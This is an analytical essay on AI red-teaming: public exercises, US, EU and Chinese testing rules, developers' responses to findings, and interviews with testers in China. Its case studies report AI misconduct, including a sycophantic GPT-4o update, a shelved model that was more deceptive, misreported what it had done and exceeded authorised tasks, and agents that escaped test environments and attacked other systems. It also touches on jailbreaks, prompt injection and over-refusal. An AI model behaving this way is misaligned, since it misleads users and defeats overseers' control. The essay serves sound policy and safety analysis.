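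The organisers published their report in April 2024, eight months after the event and two months later than planned. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. They object that such events let people test only systems that companies have already built, and argue that the public should also have a say during development. They do think the events teach people how models fail.

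Other public exercises followed, all voluntary for developers. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the stronger focus on process and rigour at DEF CON in 2024. Singapore's media authority, IMDA, ran a contest that year to find harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages, and a second multilingual contest in 2026.

### US orders: from reporting results to offering access

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of the July promise a legal duty. It defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the system's developers. Its examples included discriminatory replies, unexpected behaviour and possible misuse, so the definition covered both content harms and national-security risks.

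The order required companies to report results from tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, so a company that had done none would have had little to report. Singh and colleagues and The Washington Post both describe the order more broadly, as requiring companies to red-team their most advanced models.

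Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the order's call for "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing". NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI. It describes red teams of ordinary users, specialists or both, as well as teams in which people work alongside AI. It recommends that team members have varied backgrounds and that organisations analyse the results further before acting on them. But it sets no pass mark, so a company that follows the guide can still decide for itself what result is good enough.

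President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a change of course in June 2026, when Trump signed a new order on AI security and a national-security memorandum. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026).

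An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing after industry objected. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the underlying logic of the two presidents' orders "structurally identical" because both give the government information about powerful models before their public release. But Biden required companies to share their own test results, whereas Trump invites them to let the government test the models itself, as several already do under agreements with CAISI. Government testers may find problems the developer missed, but they can test a model only if the developer agrees.

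In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to publish the framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders can't judge how demanding the reviews are.

The White House Accord, signed that month, concerns internal controls and outside auditors, and has no legal force. A company could have good controls on paper without anyone red-teaming its models.

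A broad legal definition can also let weak testing count as red-teaming. In one bill, the Senate Commerce Committee defines red-teaming as "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system". Unlike Biden's definition, this one doesn't mention flaws or harms, so a developer could arguably meet it by running the same 20 old attacks before every launch.

### Why an audit duty is not a red-teaming duty

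Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 all deal with outside audits or certification. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed having private organisations certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct.

An organisation can pass an audit even if its attacks are weak. Suppose the library promises to run 1,000 attacks on its detective-novel chatbot after every update. An auditor finds 1,000 attacks in the records and correctly concludes that the library kept its promise. But if every attack asked directly for the murderer's name, the chatbot may still give away the ending to anyone who asks about the sequel.

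An audit duty leads to red-teaming only if the standard that the auditor checks against requires it. That standard could be a law or a safety plan that the developer wrote itself. A developer with a vague plan is less likely to fail an audit than one that made detailed promises. A register of auditors like the one in AB 1405 could improve their quality, but it doesn't require anyone to red-team a model.

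Unlike red-teaming of the finished model, an audit can reveal that a company published only its most flattering results.

### The European Union's duty to test

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, contains the clearest legal duty to red-team. Article 55 applies to developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks.

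The developer must also describe its internal or external adversarial testing in technical documentation, which the Commission can request. The law does not require the developer to publish that documentation, and Article 55 does not set a number of attacks or a pass mark.

Signing the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible systemic risks. The code lists red-teaming as one evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations.

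The code requires more than repeating known tests. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, and must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can do without them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can run advanced tests, but it could also excuse a developer that offered terms no good evaluator would accept. Signatories publish summaries of their safety reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

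Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer could be in breach if it never looked for jailbreaks, though a successful jailbreak is not in itself an offence. This gives developers a reason to test, but less reason to test imaginatively, because they must deal with each serious risk they find. The Commission's power to run its own evaluations helps counter this, since developers would rather find embarrassing faults before the regulator does.

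### China's numerical tests

China has gone furthest in defining safety tests numerically. Its national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document sets out how to meet the security-assessment requirement in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Companies include the assessment report when they file their services with the authorities.

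The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list includes both political speech that other governments would protect and dangers that most developers test for.

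The company builds banks of test questions and a list of keywords, then draws samples from the banks.

| Item | Size and updating | Sample and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | At least 10,000; weekly updates | No separate pass mark |
| Questions that might draw a harmful reply | At least 2,000; monthly updates | At least 1,000 questions; at least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; monthly updates | At least 300 questions; at least 95% refused |
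| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 questions; no more than 5% refused |

A company must reach 90% on the main test in each of three separate checks, one by human reviewers, one using keywords and one using a classifier. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

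These numbers do not all have the same force. In TC260-003, the pass marks use "shall" but most of the minimum sizes use "should", and missing a "should" does not affect the overall conclusion. The national successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, keeps the 90% pass mark in its main text but moves the keyword counts, question banks and refusal rates to an appendix marked "for Reference". A standards catalogue, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists the whole standard as recommended. In introducing the English translation, CSET's editor questions how strictly the authorities can enforce the tougher measures in such a competitive industry.

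The 2025 standard also lets a company decide how many times a user can enter forbidden material before the company must act, for example by suspending service. The 2024 document set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day.

#### What a 90% pass can hide

The pass mark applies to the whole sample, with no minimum for each risk. Suppose a question bank holds 2,000 questions, 50 of them about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of the 50. The model could fail all 25, pass everything else and score 97.5%. It could fail every question on four risks of that size and still reach 90%.

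The refusal test has the same gap. If each risk has 20 of the 500 questions, a sample of 300 includes about 12 on any one risk. A model can pass while answering 15 questions it should refuse, so it could fail every sampled question on one risk and still pass.

The company also writes the questions. The 2025 standard defines a test bank as questions that can make the model produce risky replies, which does call for real attacks. But harder questions lower the company's score, so a team can pass easily by filling its bank with obvious ones. The standard also suggests, as a possible safety measure, using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If the questions stay the same, a good score becomes less informative.

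The numerical requirements still have advantages over a promise to red-team responsibly. Every company has to examine all 31 risks, measure excessive refusals and update its material regularly, which none of the American texts requires. A regulator can also check the number of questions far more easily than it can judge whether a campaign was thorough.

The 2024 document also makes individuals accountable. A company may hire an outside agency to run the assessment, but if it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report. The company can report that its service does not meet a requirement, as long as it explains why and, if its measures fell short, how it plans to comply. This gives companies an incentive to be honest, provided that the authorities don't treat every admission as grounds for rejection.

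### Who gains from finding a failure?

The table compares the texts that deal directly with testing.

| Text | Binding? | Who tests | What they test | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commitments, July 2023 | No | Company staff and outside experts | New models beyond the frontier, especially for weapons, cyber, tool use, self-copying and social risks | Report with adversarial test results | None stated |
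| US order, October 2023 | Yes, until January 2025 | Developer | The most powerful models | Nothing required; results go to the government | None in the order |
| NIST profile, July 2024 | No | The organisation decides | Risks of generative AI | Nothing required | None |
| US order, June 2026 | No | Government, if given access | Advanced models before release | Review framework not public as of September 2026 | None for refusing access |
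| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Developer; outside evaluators too, under the code | Systemic risks | Nothing under Article 55; some summaries under the code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Chinese standards, 2024 and 2025 | Recommended standard that supports official filing | Company or outside agency | 31 listed risks | No test results; report goes to the authorities | None in the standards |

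Participants at DEF CON earned points for finding failures, and bug bounties pay for them. Most of the other arrangements reward developers for showing that they did the testing or that the model passed. The Chinese pass mark gives the weakest incentive to search hard, because every new kind of failure that a company adds to its question bank makes the test harder to pass. Article 55 gives a stronger incentive because it requires developers to look for risks and exposes them to a fine if they don't.

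Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". A legal requirement makes this more tempting, because a company can cite its compliance with the law as well as the test itself. Regulators could make an empty exercise harder to defend by requiring developers to report the hours spent, the versions attacked and the number of previously unknown failures found. They would have to treat a high number of failures as a sign of good testing, because companies that expected to be punished for them would soon find fewer.

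## What happens after a red team finds a problem

A developer can respond to a red team's finding in six main ways. Suppose a tester finds a question that makes the library's chatbot reveal the murderer. The table lists the library's options alongside similar decisions by AI developers.

| Outcome | The library's chatbot | A developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Retrain it to handle the question | Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection |
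| Added filter | Block replies that identify the murderer | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters |
| Restricted access | Let only librarians use it | Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026 |
| Delay | Postpone the launch until staff understand the fault | Anthropic held Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days |
| Accepted risk | Launch it with a spoiler warning | OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts |
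| Cancelled release | Abandon this version | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

Developers often combine these responses. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices about biological weapons in internal tests. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with real-time filters, monitoring of conversations afterwards, and access controls. Anthropic also ran an uplift trial using a newly discovered jailbreak. Such a trial can show how much a gap in the filters matters. Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos, announcing on 7 April 2026 that the model was too powerful for public release, according to The Next Web.

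Product teams usually handle small repairs, and at Microsoft they handle all of them, because the red team only identifies risks. Senior managers decide whether to move a launch date. Their decision depends partly on whether the failed test is *blocking*, meaning that a model can't launch until it passes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company's blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches.

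The public learns most about major launches because OpenAI publishes system cards for them. A routine update to an existing chatbot may get only a release note.

### Anthropic's ten-day hold

In February 2025, results from a controlled trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was about to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied the results for several hours but still didn't know whether the model was safe, according to TIME (2026). Anthropic delayed the release for ten days, until it was certain the model was safe.

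TIME doesn't report the trial's size, but a small trial can easily produce an unclear result. Suppose three of ten people complete a task using only the internet, and six of another ten complete it using both the internet and a model. The success rate doubled, but even if the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 18% of the time.

Ten days is enough time to recheck the grading or question the model further, but not to run anything like the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. TIME doesn't explain what settled the matter, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic gathered new evidence or reinterpreted what it had.

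The decisive evidence came from an uplift trial rather than a jailbreak or other attack, and the red team's job was to interpret it. TIME doesn't report who ordered the hold.

Anthropic had a written policy for such cases. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a model that was too risky had to wait until the company had reduced the danger sufficiently. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't guarantee in advance that its safeguards would be adequate, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A red team that needs more time to understand an unclear result may now find it harder to insist on a pause.

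### OpenAI's shorter testing periods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight employees and outside testers (Jikguard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless" (quoted in City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

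OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation shortens some tests, but experts still need time to learn how to question a model. A short schedule also leaves engineers fewer ways to fix what testers find. If testers find a serious fault three days before a launch, engineers can add a filter or change the system prompt, but they probably can't retrain and retest the model in time.

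Former employees also objected that OpenAI had tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. One told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The Decoder raised a separate concern about *fine-tuning*, or training a model further on specialised material. Testers can fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a biology result from a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no such result for newer models.

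The complaint about time is believable, because Apollo Research and SecureBio each had only a few days to test GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But a short schedule doesn't prove that testers missed something. These complaints also concern testing in general, so they don't show whether red-teaming decided any particular launch.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

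Part of the cause was how OpenAI trained the update. The company uses several *reward signals* to score a model's replies during reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so there is reason to test the final model even when it seems nearly identical to an earlier checkpoint.

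Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which a company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

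The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement. OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in these tests, so it was partly judging the model by the same kind of approval it had trained the model to get. Casper and colleagues' experiment on false statements had a similar flaw.

OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted positively to it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

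The A/B test therefore outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI calls the testers' work "vibe checks" and lists it separately from red-teaming. It red-teams frontier models and risky new kinds of product, but mentions no red-teaming of this update. A red team looking for jailbreaks might have missed the fault anyway, since the chatbot flattered people even when no one was trying to make it misbehave. A tester playing someone in distress would have been more likely to notice.

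Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected little change.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller second one, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. The second explanation disclosed the testers' doubts as well as the good test scores, but only after the update had failed in public.

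### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the authorised task without checking first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, didn't say which two (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps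 GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Jain said the model also showed less "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But a model that keeps trying may also be more likely to work around a restriction when it should stop and ask for permission. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

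The decisive evidence came from internal alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that a red team had to trick the model into misbehaving. OpenAI announced its decision a day before its annual developer conference.

The decision was consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over deception. But the public knows only the general kinds of fault, not the model's scores or the standard it failed to meet. It is also unclear who made the decision. The board's safety committee has the power to halt a release, but the press accounts don't say whether it was involved.

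OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. In August, it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. On 20 September, a different model got around controls meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Another incident might have harmed OpenAI more than cancelling a launch, so this decision is weak evidence of what it would do under less pressure.

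### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

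If OpenAI's staff saw the signs and ignored them, they accepted the risk, but if they missed the signs, the company's monitoring failed before anyone had a decision to make.

Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's law against unfair business practices. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. It had already called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

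No court has tested the allegations in California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) stresses. Bonta promoted the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI.

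The case could bring out internal records showing how OpenAI handled earlier warnings. California complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

### Why the published cases aren't typical

People usually learn about these decisions when someone has a reason to reveal them. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, discussed the ten-day hold with TIME, and the story makes his company look careful. According to Fortune (2025), his team is the only one at an AI company with a mandate both to test models and to publicise its findings widely. TIME disclosed that Salesforce, which the magazine's owner runs, has invested in Anthropic.

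OpenAI explained its GPT-4o decision after users had experienced the result. Its shorter testing periods became news because people spoke to a newspaper. Even serious incidents can stay private for a while. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

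Suppose red teams find serious problems before 100 planned launches. Developers delay ten of the launches and go ahead with the other 90, five of which cause harm that becomes public. If the developers publicise five of the delays, outsiders know of five delays and five harmful launches. They might conclude that a serious finding delays a launch half the time, and that launching despite one always causes harm. In fact, developers delayed only 10% of the launches, and 85 of the 90 that went ahead caused no harm that the public noticed.

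The cases missing from the public record are mostly faults that developers fixed without disclosing them and risks they accepted without visible consequences. For each launch, developers could publish the number of serious findings and how many they fixed, filtered or accepted, without describing any attacks. An outside assessor would need to check a sample against internal records, because a company could improve its figures by classifying more findings as minor.

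## Whether routine use widened red-teaming or narrowed it

Suppose a library's first red team spends a month attacking one chatbot in any way it likes. Five years later the library has chatbots in 40 branches and tests each in an afternoon with the same 500 attacks. Its red-teaming now covers far more systems but looks for fewer kinds of trouble, so it has widened in one sense and narrowed in another.

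Routine use could widen red-teaming by some measures and narrow it by others. These measures include the number of systems tested, the kinds of harm and languages covered, the range of testers, how free they are to look for the unexpected, how open the results are, and how much power testers have over design.

### What red-teamers in China describe

The most direct evidence about everyday red-teaming comes from *Organization Matters*, a study of online interviews with 17 people in China. Most tested AI for technology companies, in fields such as e-commerce, fashion, school lessons and psychological therapy. Two worked for outsourcing firms and five were university researchers. The first two interviews were used to refine the questions, and the study's counts appear to cover the other 15.

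Eleven participants said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, a serious finding means redoing finished work and perhaps missing the launch date. One participant, who tested a virtual fitting room for clothes and make-up, said people at her company joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

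Some managers favored the defenders, known as the *blue team*. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into weather-prediction software through a backdoor, paused the sensors that fed the AI and produced false reports of disasters. The leaders at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion. They later became furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

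Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms, which have a commercial reason to keep clients happy. Red teams could also be outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

#### Working from a list

Other testers had little room to search from the start. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor online opinion. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms. At a social media company whose AI writes comments under people's posts, four testers divided a keyword list among themselves. One said they discussed only their assigned keywords, never a broader goal.

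China's testing standards call for keyword lists, so compiling them may help a company satisfy the authorities. But a keyword list can't catch a harmful reply that uses ordinary words.

A participant at an e-commerce company said her employer would avoid being the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". Safety violations were common in the industry, she said, so regulators were unlikely to single out the company, and being the safest would make the product worse for customers. This makes commercial sense if regulators punish only the worst offender, because once a company does better than one rival, further testing costs money without reducing its chance of a penalty.

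#### Little trust in automated tools

Eleven of the 15 testers had high hopes for automated red-teaming, which might have freed them from some repetitive work. But they did not rely on the available tools, which they described as inaccurate, ineffective or unsuited to their needs. One exception was a tester who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to attack a model. He used ChatGPT to rewrite each false story in many ways, and said that his red team, rather than the blue team, then began to lead the exercises.

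The interviews took place before some of the strongest automated attackers appeared, so this distrust may not last. But better tools wouldn't help a tester whose manager wanted the defenders to win.

#### Harms that product teams noticed

Some participants described more thoughtful work. The manager of an AI product for schools told his team to look for answers that were misleading or "not good" for children, even if nobody would call them harmful. At a company developing an AI therapist, staff contacted test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to help.

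The same company had invited psychologists to guide the AI's training. Their standard questionnaires worked in a clinic, but chatbot users often found them confusing or annoying, so the company shortened them. Even with the psychologists' expertise, the company had to learn how people would react to the product.

#### How much the interviews can show

The study is small, and participants helped recruit one another, so some may have shared employers or opinions. More than half had under a year's experience, and junior testers can report what a boss hinted but may not know why the company made a decision. The researchers don't identify any employer as a frontier developer. China's rules on political speech also probably make keyword lists more common there than elsewhere.

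The interviews also don't cover any company over time, so they can show that red-teaming was narrow in some workplaces but not that it had once been broader. The closest comparison is with the university researchers, who chose their methods more freely and were more willing to share findings with regulators. But university researchers have no launch to delay and usually no product to protect.

The study is therefore good evidence that routine work can become narrow because testers arrive late, work from somebody else's list and depend on people who want good news. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

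### The case for routine red-teaming

For most products, the realistic alternative to routine red-teaming is no red-teaming at all. Critics often compare routine red-teaming instead with an ideal in which skilled testers have plenty of time and freedom. Occasional research projects protect only the few systems that researchers choose. Anthropic's 2022 experiment, for example, was unusually thorough, but it did not help a bank that was about to launch its own chatbot.

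Routine use also lets a company build up a store of attacks and a permanent staff who learn which faults keep coming back. CSET stresses that one exercise records a model's behaviour only at a particular moment, so a company has to repeat the work to learn whether the model has become safer.

Wider coverage can outweigh a loss of depth. Suppose that in a year a research team tests two products and finds 30 faults in each, while a routine programme tests 100 products and finds five in each. The research team finds 60 faults and the routine programme finds 500. The routine programme protects many more people, unless the faults it misses are much more serious than the ones it finds.

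The table gives a separate answer for each part of the question.

| Part of the question | Effect of routine use | What the studies don't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems tested | Wider, at least at Microsoft | Share of all AI products that anyone red-teams |
| Kinds of harm | Wider across large developers; very narrow for some individual testers | Serious faults found for each kind of harm |
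| Languages and testers | Mixed | Hours of testing in each language; changes in who does the work |
| Freedom to look for the unexpected | Restricted in some workplaces; no general trend established | Share of findings that fit no existing category |
| Openness of results | More regular reports, but few complete records | Share of serious findings that developers publish |
| Power over design | Weak in many workplaces; no clear trend | Designs that developers changed or dropped because of a red team |

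### More products, but not every update

The evidence for wider coverage is strongest at Microsoft, whose central red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this work aims to imitate real attacks on whole systems, not just test models.

Majumdar and colleagues make a common criticism when they argue that AI red-teaming concentrates on the model and neglects the people and software around it. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Attacking only the language model won't reveal a fault in that exchange. Microsoft's testers did find a fault outside the model, in an outdated component of a video-processing application, which partly answers the criticism.

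Microsoft's account can't show what everyone else does. The company has a long history in computer security and can afford specialists who understand both models and ordinary software. A small company that buys a tool and runs it on a chatbot may still test little more than the model's replies.

Even large developers ration their most thorough tests. A safety specialist told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teamed major releases but not minor updates, because a full exercise for every change of settings would be expensive and slow down experiments. This is reasonable if the company can tell which changes are minor, but OpenAI expected little effect from the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people.

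### More kinds of harm, unevenly tested

Large developers now test for harms ranging from self-harm advice to cyberattacks, and Microsoft's red team has added content harms to its original work on security.

Research has been less balanced, with more papers on risks that people judge differently, such as hate speech, than on risks that almost everyone would reject, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers they found on red-teaming and jailbreaks by these two kinds of risk. Sixty-nine covered only the disputed risks, 19 only the agreed ones, 14 both and two neither. Disputed risks therefore appeared in 80% of the papers and agreed ones in 32%.

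Feffer and colleagues think this takes attention away from failures that are unacceptable in any context. They also cite research in which models trained to avoid disputed harms refused harmless requests, such as a question about how to buy a can of Coke.

Their criticism depends heavily on how they sorted the papers. They counted questions about building a bomb as a disputed risk, partly because people can find related information in an encyclopedia. Many developers would put such questions in the other group. People can also disagree about what counts as hate speech and still agree that a particular reply is vicious. Still, the figures show that the imbalance existed in published research by January 2024, so companies' launch routines can't be the only cause.

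A company can test for more harms while giving each tester a narrower job. If a library hires ten people to test its chatbot and assigns each of them one kind of spoiler to look for, it may check for more kinds of spoiler than before. But a tester who notices that the chatbot is rude to children may have nowhere to report it.

### Who gets to test, and in which languages

Red-teaming practitioners interviewed by Singh and colleagues described three kinds of useful knowledge. Some testers know how AI systems fail, some know a field such as medicine, and some know how people in a particular place or community will understand a reply. At the DEF CON event, a community college student asked a chatbot about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. Few security engineers would have thought to ask about that town or been able to judge the answer.

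An AI governance specialist complained that companies had begun to undervalue skill in testing, recruiting people with no training in red-teaming and then treating their results as valid. The complaint has some merit, because the student could recognise an empty answer about her town but might not know how to find out whether the chatbot treated thousands of other towns the same way. A good team would pair her with someone who knows how to test that.

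Majumdar and colleagues cite earlier research that found most testing was limited to English. Some developers have since tested in more languages. Anthropic ran single-message tests of Claude Opus 5 in seven languages, and Singapore has organised two multilingual contests. These examples show that wider testing is possible, but not how much of a typical campaign is in languages other than English.

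A more varied red team isn't always a sign of progress. A participant in *Organization Matters* said that her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, because some men had found the work distressing and managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, and only two of the study's 17 participants were women.

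Testers also need to know whom they are trying to protect. When the researchers asked, participants gave vague answers, such as people who believe others easily or teenagers whose mental health might suffer. Few had used research on their product's users. One outsourcing firm recruited especially aggressive users for its red team, which would help it learn what a determined abuser might do, but not how the product might hurt a lonely teenager.

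### Looking for what nobody expected

The complaint that routine use narrowed red-teaming is most convincing when it concerns freedom to explore. A security specialist told Singh and colleagues that much of what people called AI red-teaming was "just scanning for normal things" that a company should have checked anyway. In his view, a red team should look for problems those checks did not cover.

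Another interviewee said that a list of harms can limit a search. A list of ten known harms helps him test a system for all ten, but people tend to fall back on the list even when organisers invite them to look beyond it. Their report then describes problems in every listed category, which makes the list appear complete.

Working closely with developers can have a similar effect. A university researcher in *Organization Matters* observed that red-teamers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, where their colleagues have already prepared defences. Another participant's manager told testers to use their imagination and avoid any method already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. Encouraging imagination was sensible, but ruling out published methods was risky, since old attacks on Gemini sometimes worked better than new ones.

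Early research campaigns also explored a limited range of harms. Anthropic let its crowdworkers choose which harms to test, and none of them asked for malicious code. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get. Letting testers choose their subjects doesn't broaden the testing much when they are in a hurry or earn more by finishing quickly.

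Feffer and colleagues examined six public cases and found no crowd of testers that had both open instructions and generous resources. Such a group might explore more widely because its members could spend a day on an idea that failed. It would also need specialists to judge the results.

Routine funding could pay for that sort of exploratory work. Google set up its Content Adversarial Red Team partly to look for "unknown unknowns", so a permanent team doesn't have to spend all its time on known problems. A company that wants to protect time for this work could reserve a fixed share of testers' hours for unscripted attacks and count how many findings required a new category of harm. If the count stayed at zero for years, the testers were most likely looking in the same places.

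### More reports, but limited openness

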